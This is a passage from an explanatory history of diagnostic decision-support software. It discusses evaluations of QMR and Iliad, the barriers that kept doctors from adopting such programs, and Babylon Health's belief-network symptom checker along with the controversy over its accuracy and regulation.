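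However, each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of. A program's list can therefore help even a specialist, although a relevant diagnosis is not necessarily correct. The researchers concluded that the programs should be used by physicians who can pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest, but they had not tested whether physicians can do this.

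### The same program with different users

Researchers in Calgary tested QMR on a less selected group of patients. They screened the records of 1,144 consecutive patients on a hospital teaching unit and kept the 154 who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and later received a proven diagnosis. Two physicians who knew QMR but were not experts in it each entered what doctors had known at the time of referral. QMR put the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions in 62 cases (40 per cent) for one physician and 56 (36 per cent) for the other.

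The two totals are close, but the 62 successes and the 56 could have involved largely different patients, so QMR may not have given both physicians the same answers. To learn how much the answer depends on the user, an examiner would have to compare the two lists patient by patient.

Gaps in QMR's knowledge base explain only a few of the failures. The knowledge base contained the correct disease in 137 of the 154 cases, and among those the success rates were only 45 and 41 per cent. QMR included the correct diagnosis somewhere on its list in 65 per cent of all cases, but some lists named more than 150 diseases, and QMR ranked one patient's abscess of the ovary and fallopian tube 156th.

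The stage at which a doctor consults the program also seems to matter. In another test, on 27 published case conferences, QMR listed the correct diagnosis in its top five 93 per cent of the time, but its users had entered everything known by the end of each case, including laboratory results. The Calgary researchers pointed out that doctors want help early and are unlikely to consult a computer once the diagnosis is clear. The choice of patients may explain part of the gap between 93 and 40 per cent, but testing on complete records can clearly make a program look much better than it would be when a doctor needs it.

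None of these tests measured whether a doctor diagnosed better after reading the list. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, measured this with 216 participants at three American universities that had not helped to develop the programs. A third were faculty physicians, a third senior residents and a third fourth-year medical students. Each participant took nine difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses for each, then consulted either Iliad or QMR and revised the list.

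After participants used the program, their lists' average quality score rose from 5.7 to 6.1, and the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5 to 45.4 per cent. The gain in correct diagnoses was a net one, because participants added the correct diagnosis in 12.0 per cent of cases but removed a correct diagnosis they had already written down in 6.0 per cent.

Even the net gain may not be entirely due to the programs. The trial had no group that looked at the cases a second time without them, and some participants might have improved their lists just by thinking again.

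QMR improved the quality scores by 0.45 standard deviations and Iliad by 0.20, even though Iliad covered more diseases (920 against 623) and gave each one a probability. This result doesn't support the idea that a sounder method of calculation makes a program more helpful. It also doesn't show that QMR's scores are better than Iliad's probabilities, because different people used the two programs, and the programs differed in their medical content and screens.

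Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, examined which cases benefit from such a system. They gave QMR and a set of written cases to 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors. The cases varied in difficulty and in how useful QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on the easier cases, but they probably would have done so without a computer, and the study had no unaided group for comparison. They also did better on the cases where QMR could provide good information, and were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. Irrelevant suggestions on the same list did not prevent them from using the helpful ones, which gives some support to the hope expressed in 1994.

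### Why a program's accuracy does not predict the doctor's

The results for doctor and program together depend on how often the doctor gains a correct diagnosis and how often the doctor loses one:

share correct with the program = d × (1 − l) + (1 − d) × g

Here d is the share of cases the doctor gets right alone, l is the share of those that the doctor then gets wrong, and g is the share of the rest that the doctor corrects. In the trial by Friedman and colleagues, participants lost about 15.3 per cent of their correct diagnoses and gained about 19.8 per cent of those they had missed. The formula gives 0.395 × 0.847 + 0.605 × 0.198, or 0.454, the share reported in the trial.

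The program's accuracy affects the result only through l and g, which also depend on whether the program lists correct diagnoses that the doctor missed and whether the doctor accepts them. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 40 of 100 cases and two programs each list the correct diagnosis in 60. With either program, the doctor accepts half of the correct suggestions that are new to them and drops a quarter of their own correct diagnoses that the program doesn't list.

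| Number of cases out of 100 | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Program lists the correct diagnosis | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor already had it | 40 | 20 |
| Doctor had missed it | 20 | 40 |
| Doctor gains the correct diagnosis | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor drops the correct diagnosis | 0 | 5 |
| Doctor correct after using the program | 50 | 55 |

Program B helps the doctor more because it is right in cases the doctor gets wrong, although the two programs would score equally if tested alone. Program A mostly confirms what the doctor already thinks. Program B's advantage would grow with a doctor who was better at rejecting bad advice, and it could disappear with a more suggestible one.

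Real programs complicate this further because the user influences what the program displays. *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 2003) reported on 70 residents who each diagnosed four difficult cases with QMR. The researchers chose cases for which QMR, used as well as possible, would rank the correct diagnosis in its top 20. They saved the last screen each resident looked at, so they knew what the resident had seen.

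Residents who suspected the correct diagnosis beforehand were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. The residents who most needed the suggestion were therefore less likely to receive it. They also tended to keep their original diagnoses, even though each had two to four hours of training and two months' access to QMR. Changes in their answers were related to whether the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten on the screen.

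If doctors hold on to their first ideas, a program might help more by making suggestions before they have any. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes an online trial of this idea, in which 297 general practitioners each diagnosed nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking for further information. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diseases they could not yet rule out. A third group had no help.

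Early suggestions improved accuracy by 6 percentage points over no help (odds ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Late suggestions produced no clear improvement (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.37). The intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't establish that early suggestions are better than late ones, but its results are consistent with the study of residents. Most of the older programs gave their advice late, after the doctor had examined the patient and formed an opinion.

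### The time and work a consultation took

Few people could have used INTERNIST-1, even if it had been faster. Miller recalls that it ran on a shared computer at Stanford, and that only people with a research grant from the National Institutes of Health could get an account. The program was also slow, with consultations lasting an hour or more, and slowness is the most obvious explanation for the low use of diagnostic programs.

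Later programs were much quicker. QMR answered in seconds to a few minutes. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that doctors in children's hospitals who used ISABEL, another diagnostic program, spent a median of 1 minute 38 seconds on its advice. That time included revising their plans and filling in a survey, but apparently not entering the findings. The score for their lists of diagnoses rose by 6.9 points, but the score for their planned treatment and tests rose by only 1.5.

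QMR still didn't become a standard tool, so slowness cannot be the whole explanation. Doctors also rarely use the many medical belief networks that researchers have since built on much faster machines, although some later reviewers of the abdominal pain programs blamed bulky, slow hardware for those programs' limited use.

The Leeds program gives more direct evidence because Clyma and Lancaster investigated why five of the seven districts in north-west England had dropped it within a year. They interviewed people involved in the trial, including each district's chief executive, the consultant in charge of the system and clerical staff. They identified three main problems: consultants did not support the program, junior doctors had a negative attitude towards it, and there was not enough clerical help.

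The program's accuracy was not among the three reasons, although Sutton and others were disputing it at the time. In the original Leeds trial, a research assistant had typed in the findings. A hospital that bought the program without paying for someone to do this had only part of what the researchers had tested. The interviews are weaker evidence about the junior doctors, who aren't mentioned in the list of people interviewed. The attitude attributed to them may be what their seniors believed about them.

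MYCIN's builders also came to see everyday usability as the obstacle. For their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment, they extensively revised MYCIN's methods to overcome the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of clinics.

### Who keeps the knowledge up to date

Someone has to keep revising a hand-written knowledge base as long as doctors rely on it. Miller estimates that the INTERNIST-1 and QMR knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work by 2010. Reviewing the literature for one new disease took two to four weeks of full-time work, and the team repeated the review every five to ten years, or sooner if important new information appeared.

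The findings listed for a disease change more slowly than its treatments. Miller puts the rate at 1 to 3 per cent a year for a typical disease. With an average of 85 findings for each of about 620 diseases, that is still between 500 and 1,600 changes a year. The best treatments can change within a few years, so a program like MYCIN, which recommends drugs, would need revising more often than one that only diagnoses.

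Clinicians could at least share the work of building disease profiles. In one experiment, clinicians at seven distant sites received the same 109 articles about perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, and a program that guided them in building a profile of the disease. Their profiles were very similar. This suggests that a knowledge base need not depend on one expert's memory, though the experiment covered only one disease and gave everyone the same articles.

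Paying for the work was harder. Miller explains that research agencies stop funding a program once it needs maintenance instead of new ideas, which leaves its home institution, its users or a company to pay. Fred Masarie, one of QMR's programmers, left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation later bought the company. By 2010 QMR was no longer on sale.

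The cost of upkeep helps explain why programs disappeared, but not why doctors ignored them while they were still up to date. If many doctors had been willing to pay for QMR, its owner could have afforded to maintain it.

### The oracle model

Miller and his colleague Masarie thought that developers had misunderstood what doctors wanted. In the 1970s, developers expected a doctor to enter everything about a patient and then wait for the diagnosis, as ancient Greeks waited for an oracle. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that this ambitious model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs, including their own INTERNIST-1. Miller later added that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case.

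One of the Calgary patients illustrates his point. A man with diabetes had arthritis, fever and night sweats and was becoming less and less alert. He had an infection of the blood and joints, which was not among the 85 diseases QMR listed. The researchers observed that a clinician would have recognised the signs of infection immediately.

*Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign of INTERNIST-1 into QMR as replacing the oracle with a more interactive, user-controlled approach. QMR could act as an electronic textbook, for example by listing the diseases that most resemble gout. A doctor could enter a few puzzling findings together and get a ranked list of possibilities. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia, the list had 135 entries, headed by an infection of the heart valves. QMR could also critique the doctor's own diagnosis by listing the findings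 it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the questions worth asking next.

QMR provides a rough test of Miller and Masarie's argument, because it kept INTERNIST-1's medical knowledge but changed how doctors used it. Unlike INTERNIST-1, QMR became a commercial product, which suggests that the way doctors used INTERNIST-1 had been an obstacle. QMR's sales later faltered, so there were other obstacles too.

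Miller hypothesizes that QMR sold poorly because customers did not get enough training. Before it went on sale, the team gave free copies to physicians who attended a tutorial of three half-days. They found that even highly capable clinicians could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture and demonstration. Doctors had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. The days spent learning the program also partly offset the hour saved during a consultation.

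### Too little proof of benefit

Doctors also had little evidence that the effort would help their patients. In the trial of Iliad and QMR, doctors gained about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 consultations with the program. If each consultation took ten minutes, that would be nearly three hours per extra correct diagnosis. The trial used cases chosen to be difficult, and the programs would probably help less often with ordinary patients, whom doctors usually diagnose correctly on their own. Doctors who declined to use the programs could therefore have been making a reasonable decision rather than showing prejudice against computers.

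Belief networks have the same problem. Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, searched 3,810 papers and examined 116 of them, published between 2012 and 2018, which described 111 systems meant to support medical decisions. Their earlier work had found many such systems in the literature but none in use in front-line care. From the papers they collected six kinds of barrier:

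- inadequate data
- doctors' resistance to new technology
- models that doctors do not find credible
- no demonstrated effect on clinical decisions
- poor accuracy
- no evidence that the model works for other patients

The list shows what the builders of belief networks consider obstacles, since the review did not ask doctors. The builders described the benefits of their networks at length but rarely mentioned barriers, and even more rarely connected a barrier with a way of overcoming it. Kyrimi and colleagues conclude that this lack of thought about barriers is very likely the reason for the gap between research and use. That goes further than their evidence, because they had no comparison group of widely used networks whose builders had thought harder about the barriers.

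Their account of what makes a model useful is more persuasive. They point out that doctors will not use a system that rarely changes their decisions, however accurate it is. Program A in the earlier example has this weakness. A builder can discover it only by recording what doctors would have decided without the program, which an accuracy test doesn't do.

### What doctors said they wanted

Developers often assumed that doctors would reject advice they could not understand. The best early evidence is *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), a survey of 146 physicians about what they expected from computer consultants and what abilities such systems would need. Shortliffe had created MYCIN, which could explain its advice.

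Respondents marked each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from −2 to 2.

| A consultation system should ... | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
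| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The doctors wanted explanations most of all and did not insist on perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if the advice was good.

The survey gives only limited support to the idea that fear of being sued stopped doctors from using the programs. Respondents were slightly inclined to expect patients to blame the programs for errors, but slightly doubted that there would be serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice. They objected more strongly to a program becoming the standard for acceptable practice. They could have been worried about liability, since a doctor who departed from such a standard might have to justify the decision in court, but professional pride could explain the objection equally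 well.

The sample was probably biased towards physicians who favoured computers. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were doctors connected with Stanford who replied to a questionnaire, which had a response rate of 41 per cent. Those who attended the course learned more about computing and then demanded more of the programs, but their expectations about the effects on medicine hardly changed. Only half of them completed the second questionnaire.

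*Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, a postal survey answered by 471 of 846 hospital consultants, found that those who did not use computers were more negative about them. The survey does not show that experience would change their minds, because doctors who already like computers are also more likely to use them. The Stanford course suggests that teaching alone may not be enough to change doctors' attitudes.

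Whether doctors used the programs is a better test than what they said. MYCIN could show the rule behind any question it asked, but it never went into routine use. The Leeds program's arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand, but five of seven districts stopped using it. Papers on belief networks often list ease of understanding as a benefit, but doctors rarely use the networks. Doctors may well reject some programs because they can't understand them, but that cannot explain why they neglected the readable ones, where having an explanation available was not enough to make the program worth the time it took.

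Doctors cannot read the knowledge stored in a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, so their use of these models tests whether they need a program's knowledge to be readable. They can still ask a model for its reasons and get a fluent reply. Teach and Shortliffe advised builders to make a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and a language model can do that even when its explanation is not faithful. If doctors readily use such models, they can do without readable knowledge, but they may still want explanations and may be unable to tell a faithful one from one that merely sounds right.

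### The programs that lasted

In the early 1990s, articles on diagnostic programs often began by admitting that none was in widespread use. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single program was widely used but called the statement misleading, because diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. Software that prints a suggested reading on an electrocardiogram is a familiar example. It deals with one kind of test and gets its data directly from the machine, so the doctor has nothing to type. Its success fits the view that time and workflow mattered more to adoption than the method of reasoning.

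Among the broad programs, DXplain lasted long enough for researchers to compare it with language models. For a time, pathologists also bought the lymph-node program that grew out of Pathfinder and used it for one difficult task in their own specialty.

Kyrimi and colleagues caution that hospitals and companies may use belief networks without publishing that they do. They mention that customers of the software company Hugin may be using MUNIN, a network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They also found signs in limited marketing material that the British company Babylon was using a belief network that it claimed was the largest in the world.

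## Babylon: a belief network inside a commercial symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company founded in 2013, used a belief network in a symptom checker for patients rather than doctors. People typed their symptoms into an app, a chatbot asked further questions, and the program listed possible causes and advised them what to do. By late 2019, people had used it more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). Few doctors had used the earlier networks, so Babylon's was unusual as an explicit model in wide use. But the company kept the model private, and most people who evaluated it could see only its answers.

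### Three layers, a cost model and a set of rules

Babylon's first chatbot had no belief network. *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (Sifted, 2023) cites Hugh Harvey, who worked on regulation at the company in 2016 and 2017, as saying that the chatbot ran on an Excel spreadsheet of clinical pathways written by junior doctors. The company began building a probabilistic model in 2017.

*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) describes a network with three layers. Risk factors such as smoking are at the top, diseases in the middle and symptoms at the bottom, and arrows run only from one layer to the next. This layout avoids one of QMR-DT's faults, the arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking. Like QMR-DT, the network uses the noisy-OR formula to keep its probability tables small.

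Medical experts drew the network's connections and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The rates of diseases and risk factors came mainly from published research and the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates disease rates by age, sex and region. Babylon could therefore adapt the program to another country by replacing those rates, a fix the Leeds program also allowed. Saurabh Johri, the company's chief scientist, told Undark that vomiting, fever and diarrhoea should suggest malaria more strongly in Rwanda than in London.

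The program also had to give advice, at one of six levels from "self-care" to "call an ambulance". It calculated a cost for each level and recommended the cheapest:

cost of advice a = sum over diseases i of P(i) × harm(i, a) + penalty(a)

Here harm(i, a) is the harm to a patient who has disease i and follows advice a, and the penalty discourages sending people to emergency care unnecessarily. Pathfinder's builders had kept a similar calculation away from users because the result depended on each patient's values. Babylon used the same harm and penalty figures for everybody and learned them partly from real cases. "Red-flag" rules overrode the calculation when certain symptoms occurred together. Thresholds based on probability and severity determined which diseases the user saw.

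Parts of the system were not readable. According to Undark, Babylon used deep learning to interpret what people typed and to speed up the calculation of probabilities. A bad answer could therefore come from the belief network, the costs, the rules, the thresholds or the deep-learning parts.

### The 2018 comparison with doctors

In June 2018 Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, announced at the Royal College of Physicians in London that the program had scored 81 per cent on a medical exam. The company also published *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which compared the program with seven general practitioners (GPs) hired for the purpose.

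Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, or descriptions of invented patients, each based on one disease. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients in mock consultations. The program and the seven doctors had to ask for most of the information, which made this a more demanding test than MYCIN's, where everyone worked from the same written summaries.

The diseases all came from the program's list, which left out skin conditions, pregnancy and children's illnesses. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the same list, so that the judges couldn't recognise a human answer by its wording. An independent senior doctor and two GPs employed by Babylon rated each set of diagnoses without knowing who had produced it. The independent doctor also set a range of acceptable advice for each patient. Advice counted as appropriate if it fell within that range, and as safe if it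 was at least as urgent as the least urgent advice in the range.

The last column of the table leaves out one doctor, Doctor B, who found the correct disease much less often than the others.

| Measure | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List includes the correct disease | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed diseases that are correct | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
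| List rated "okay" or better by the independent judge | 83.0% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, by the first Babylon GP | 52.0% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, by the second Babylon GP | 53.0% | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| Advice safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Advice appropriate | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Razzaki and colleagues concluded that the program's accuracy was comparable to the doctors' and that its advice was safer on average. The claim about accuracy is roughly right for finding the correct disease, but the ratings are less favourable. All three raters passed fewer of the program's lists than of the average doctor's, and the two GPs employed by Babylon were the harshest. The researchers still called the program's lists comparable for two of the raters, because those raters' scores for the program fell within the range of their scores for the seven doctors. Without Doctor B, however, all three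 raters placed the program below every remaining doctor. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to give shorter lists, the Babylon GPs' ratings improved markedly.

The claim about safety rests on three unsafe recommendations in 100 cases. A true rate from about 1 to 8 per cent could easily produce that result, and that range includes the doctors' rate of 6.9 per cent. Overcautious advice also counts as safe, so a program that told everyone to call an ambulance would score 100 per cent. Subtracting the appropriate advice from the safe advice gives the share that was more urgent than necessary, which was 7 per cent for Babylon and 2.6 per cent for the doctors. By the first Babylon GP's standards, the shares were 16 per cent for Babylon and 5.7 per cent for the doctors. Extra caution may be sensible for an app, but it weakens the company's argument that the program would reduce demand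 on doctors.

The exam score is even weaker evidence. Postelnicu explains in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that the Royal College of General Practitioners doesn't publish past papers, so the company used practice material. The program had the correct disease among its first three suggestions in 13 of 15 questions of one kind (87 per cent) and 27 of 36 of another (75 per cent). The headline figure of 81 per cent appears to be the average of those two percentages. Pooling the questions gives 40 out of 51, or 78 per cent.

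Babylon compared its score with 72 per cent, which the company's paper gives as the average pass mark. Every doctor who passed had therefore scored at least that much, but the trade magazine Management in Practice reported 72 per cent as the average mark for real doctors. The pass mark also applies to the whole exam, which tests many skills besides diagnosis. When Baker and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2020, they added confidence intervals and left out the exam.

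### The critics and the company's reply

Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong, who worked in health informatics, criticised the study in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (2018). They commended Babylon for publishing a fairly detailed description of the system, but objected that doctors, not patients, had entered the data. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the program could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and thought the program "might perform significantly worse".

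Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, gives more detailed objections. The company tested the program only on diseases it covered, while the doctors could not exclude diseases they were bad at diagnosing. Each doctor saw between 47 and 78 vignettes, while the program was tested on all 100, so their scores came from different sets of cases. The company's paper also contained no statistical tests. Coiera pointed out that removing Doctor B put the humans ahead on every measure of diagnosis. This is true, although their lead in the share of listed diseases that were correct is only 0.3 percentage points.

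Coiera went too far in comparing the study to testing a learned system on its training data. Razzaki and colleagues reported that they had kept the test vignettes separate from those used to develop the model. The bias came from the choice of diseases, as in the tests of INTERNIST-1 and QMR-DT.

Johri replied in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) that the study was a pilot and that the company had never intended to claim that the program could outperform doctors in natural settings. He also argued that Doctor B was a registered GP who regularly saw patients, and that without Doctor B the program still performed about as well as Doctors A and D. That is fair, but Doctors A and D each had the lowest score among the remaining doctors on at least one measure.

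Both sides agreed that the program needed testing on real patients. More than a year later, Undark found that Babylon still had no peer-reviewed randomised trial. The study had also tested a version the company had not yet released, so its results did not apply to the version patients were using at the time.

### Asking the same network a different question

Babylon's researchers later showed that a belief network's accuracy can change even when every arrow and probability stays the same. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argued in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that diagnostic programs had ranked diseases by the wrong measure. Diagnostic networks normally rank diseases by how probable each is given the findings, but a doctor wants to know which disease is causing the symptoms, and a patient can easily have a disease that isn't causing them.

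An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among such patients but unlikely to explain these symptoms. Angina, pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, is a better diagnosis.

A small network with invented figures shows how the two rankings can differ. Suppose 30 per cent of elderly smokers have emphysema, which in this network causes neither chest pain nor nausea. Only 1 per cent have angina, which causes chest pain with probability 0.8 and nausea with probability 0.4. Other causes produce each symptom in 10 per cent of patients. If a patient has both symptoms, the probability of angina rises from 1 to 28 per cent. The probability of emphysema stays at 30 per cent because the symptoms are no evidence for it, but a program that ranks by probability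 still puts emphysema first.

Richens and colleagues instead asked how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a disease were cured. They called the answer the expected disablement:

expected disablement = P(disease | findings) × average number of symptoms that would disappear if a patient with the disease were cured of it

Curing angina would not always remove a patient's chest pain, because another cause might also be producing it. Among patients with angina, chest pain and nausea, the cure would remove the chest pain in 88 per cent and the nausea in 78 per cent, so it would remove an average of 1.66 symptoms per patient.

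| Disease | Probability | Symptoms removed by a cure, if the patient has the disease | Expected disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Angina | 28% | 1.66 | 0.46 |

Questions like this, about what would have happened if something had been different, are called counterfactual. The network can compute the answers only if its arrows run from cause to effect. QMR-DT has an arrow from heart attack to smoking, so the same calculation would imply that curing a heart attack could erase a patient's history of smoking.

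The researchers compared the rankings with each other on 1,671 vignettes, and with the diagnoses of 44 doctors, who each diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes. For every case, the program listed as many diseases as the doctor had, 2.58 on average, and a list counted as correct if it included the right disease.

| Who made the list | Correct disease on the list |
|---|---|
| Doctors, on average | 71.4% |
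| Network, ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| Network, ranking by expected disablement | 77.2% |

A second counterfactual measure, which counts the symptoms that would remain if every other cause were removed, gave almost the same result, 77.3 per cent. With that measure, the program scored higher than 32 of the 44 doctors. It ranked the correct disease higher than the ordinary method did in 24.7 per cent of all vignettes and lower in 1.9 per cent. The improvement was most common for very rare diseases, at 32.9 per cent of cases. This makes sense if common diseases that explained none of the symptoms had been pushing rare ones down the list.

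The gain for the first suggestion alone was smaller, about 2.5 percentage points. The test also suited the new method, because a doctor had written each vignette's symptoms to portray one disease, and that disease was the correct answer. A patient who has emphysema needs treatment for it even if it isn't causing today's chest pain, and a program that ranks diseases only by how well they explain the symptoms could overlook the emphysema.

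The two versions shared every arrow and number, so an examiner who read the network would have found no difference between them. Yet the choice of question alone changed accuracy by almost five percentage points. Even a complete review of a program's stored knowledge is therefore not enough, because the examiner also has to know what the program calculates from it.

### Complaints about chest pain

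The best-known complaints came from David Watkins, a National Health Service (NHS) cancer specialist who posted videos of his tests online as Dr Murphy. In one test, he posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and did not mention the risk of a heart problem (*Row over Babylon’s chatbot shows lack of regulation*, 2020). In another, he entered a painful breast lump for a 66-year-old woman, and the chatbot listed osteoporosis, a bone disease, among the most likely causes (Powell, *Can the NHS crisis be solved by partnering with tech start-ups?*, 2026).

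Babylon responded in February 2020 by calling Watkins a "troll". It said he had run about 2,400 tests and found fewer than 100 results that concerned him. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) reports that the company later acknowledged 20 of his examples as "genuine errors". Those 20 are less than 1 per cent of the tests, but this isn't an error rate for patients, because Watkins chose the cases himself and presumably looked for weak spots. His tests show that the program could miss a heart attack in a patient with typical symptoms, but not how often it did.

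Two tests from September 2019 show how much an outsider can learn about a model without seeing it. Watkins told the chatbot about a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot suggested a panic attack or depression when the patient was a woman. When he changed only the sex to male, it also suggested serious heart problems and recommended emergency care.

Some difference is reasonable, because heart disease is more common in men of that age and the network's disease rates depended on sex. But a lower rate need not remove a dangerous disease from the list. The rate used for the woman could have been too low, a threshold could have hidden a disease that was quite possible according to the network's calculations, or there might have been no red-flag rule for her symptoms. Watkins could show that the answers differed but not why. Babylon's staff could have traced the cause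 in the network, as the QMR-DT team did for the man with primary aldosteronism. The company acknowledged that bias in health care was an issue but defended the program's performance.

### What the regulator said

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees the safety of medical devices in Britain, began analysing concerns about the chatbot in 2018. In early 2020 the chatbot was still registered as a class I device, the category for low-risk products. New rules would have moved many such apps into a higher class that May.

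Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. Its clinical director for devices, Duncan McPherson, then wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." McPherson added that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit, that the planned new powers were no longer due to come into force, and that confidentiality prevented him from saying more about any specific investigation. Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty.

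Both statements can be true. The letter shows that a senior official took the complaints seriously, but it contains no findings about the program. The MHRA later wrote, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had received very few reports from doctors of harm or near misses involving medical software, and that most of these did not concern symptom checkers. This is weak reassurance, because a patient wrongly advised by an app to stay at home may never mention the app to a doctor, and a doctor who does hear about it may not think to report it.

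### Why the company failed

Babylon collapsed in August 2023. Its American business went into bankruptcy proceedings, administrators took over the British one, and most of the assets went to the American company eMed, as Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed* reports. Less than two years earlier, investors had valued the company at $4.2 billion.

The causes of Babylon's failure that former employees described to Sifted were mainly commercial. The NHS paid a fixed fee for each patient, and Parsa admitted that the company lost money on every patient in Britain. Costs rose quickly in the United States, where most of the revenue came from contracts to provide care. When Babylon went public in 2021, investors withdrew at the last moment, leaving it about $300 million short. Most of these problems came from employing doctors and running clinics, and a more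 accurate network would not have solved them.

Some causes were partly technical. A headache and fever might mean a cold in Britain but dengue fever in South East Asia, so Babylon had to hire many local doctors to enter medical data for each new market. Adapting the system evidently took more than replacing a table of disease rates. The Leeds group had met the same obstacle when it took its program to other hospitals, but Babylon had promised investors rapid growth.

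Harvey was harsher, telling Sifted that the technology "ended up never working". But he left in 2017, when the company was only starting to build the belief network, so his account is better evidence about the spreadsheet than about the network that replaced it. Neither the bankruptcy nor the earlier valuation shows whether the network gave good advice.

### Readable, but by whom?

Babylon's researchers presented the network's readability as an advantage. Johri told Undark that staff could "look under the hood" and follow the program's reasoning. Baker and colleagues wrote that the model could be "internally audited" to find out why it had reached a conclusion and what needed improving. Both claims are plausible, since researchers had done this with INTERNIST-1, QMR-DT and Pathfinder, but they cover only what Babylon's own staff could do.

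Outsiders had less information. They could submit cases to the app, as Watkins did, read the company's papers, which described the layers and formulas, and examine the 100 test vignettes that the company released with the 2020 article. They could not learn from any of this how strongly the network linked chest pain to heart attack in a 59-year-old woman. In 2018, Coiera had asked the company to publish its diagnostic models so that others could validate them.

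Access to the data behind the counterfactual study improved only after publication. The article originally stated that the data were not public because they included confidential information and "proprietary models", and that a Babylon committee would review requests. The *Publisher Correction* (2020) reported that the source data file had been changed soon after publication to remove "sensitive intellectual property". The *Author Correction* (2021) stated that the supporting data were available online, with unused details of the vignettes removed or made anonymous. It also corrected errors in a results table. The 2019 version had listed 131 vignettes of very common diseases but 153 results for them, an error that any reader could find by adding up a column.

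Even with data from a research study, an outsider does not have the program that patients use. Wong told Undark that companies can change such software very quickly, so an outsider who found a fault one week could not know whether the next week's version still had it, or whether a repair had caused another. To examine the app properly, an outsider would need the network, costs, rules and thresholds for a particular version, and permission to run test cases on it.

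A company could give a regulator all of this in confidence without revealing it to competitors. The regulator could then search for false zeros, compare men and women throughout the network, and trace each failure Watkins found to its cause. But the company has to grant that access or the regulator has to require it, and Fraser and colleagues warned that without regulation, companies had "little incentive" to support independent evaluation. Without that access, Watkins could only type in symptoms and record the answers, just as if Babylon had used a neural network.

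## Learned diagnostic systems put to the same tests

American hospitals work under a similar restriction with the Epic sepsis model, a program that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic fitted a formula to past patients' records instead of having specialists write a knowledge base, so the program can show how well a learned system works in a new hospital.

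### A formula that learned from other hospitals

The first version used logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record:

log odds of sepsis = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is an item such as age or temperature, and each b is a weight that a computer fitted to the past records. Simple Bayes also becomes a sum if we take logarithms of its likelihood ratios, but a fitted formula can correct for double counting. In the example of tenderness and flinching, flinching would get a weight of about zero if there were enough records.

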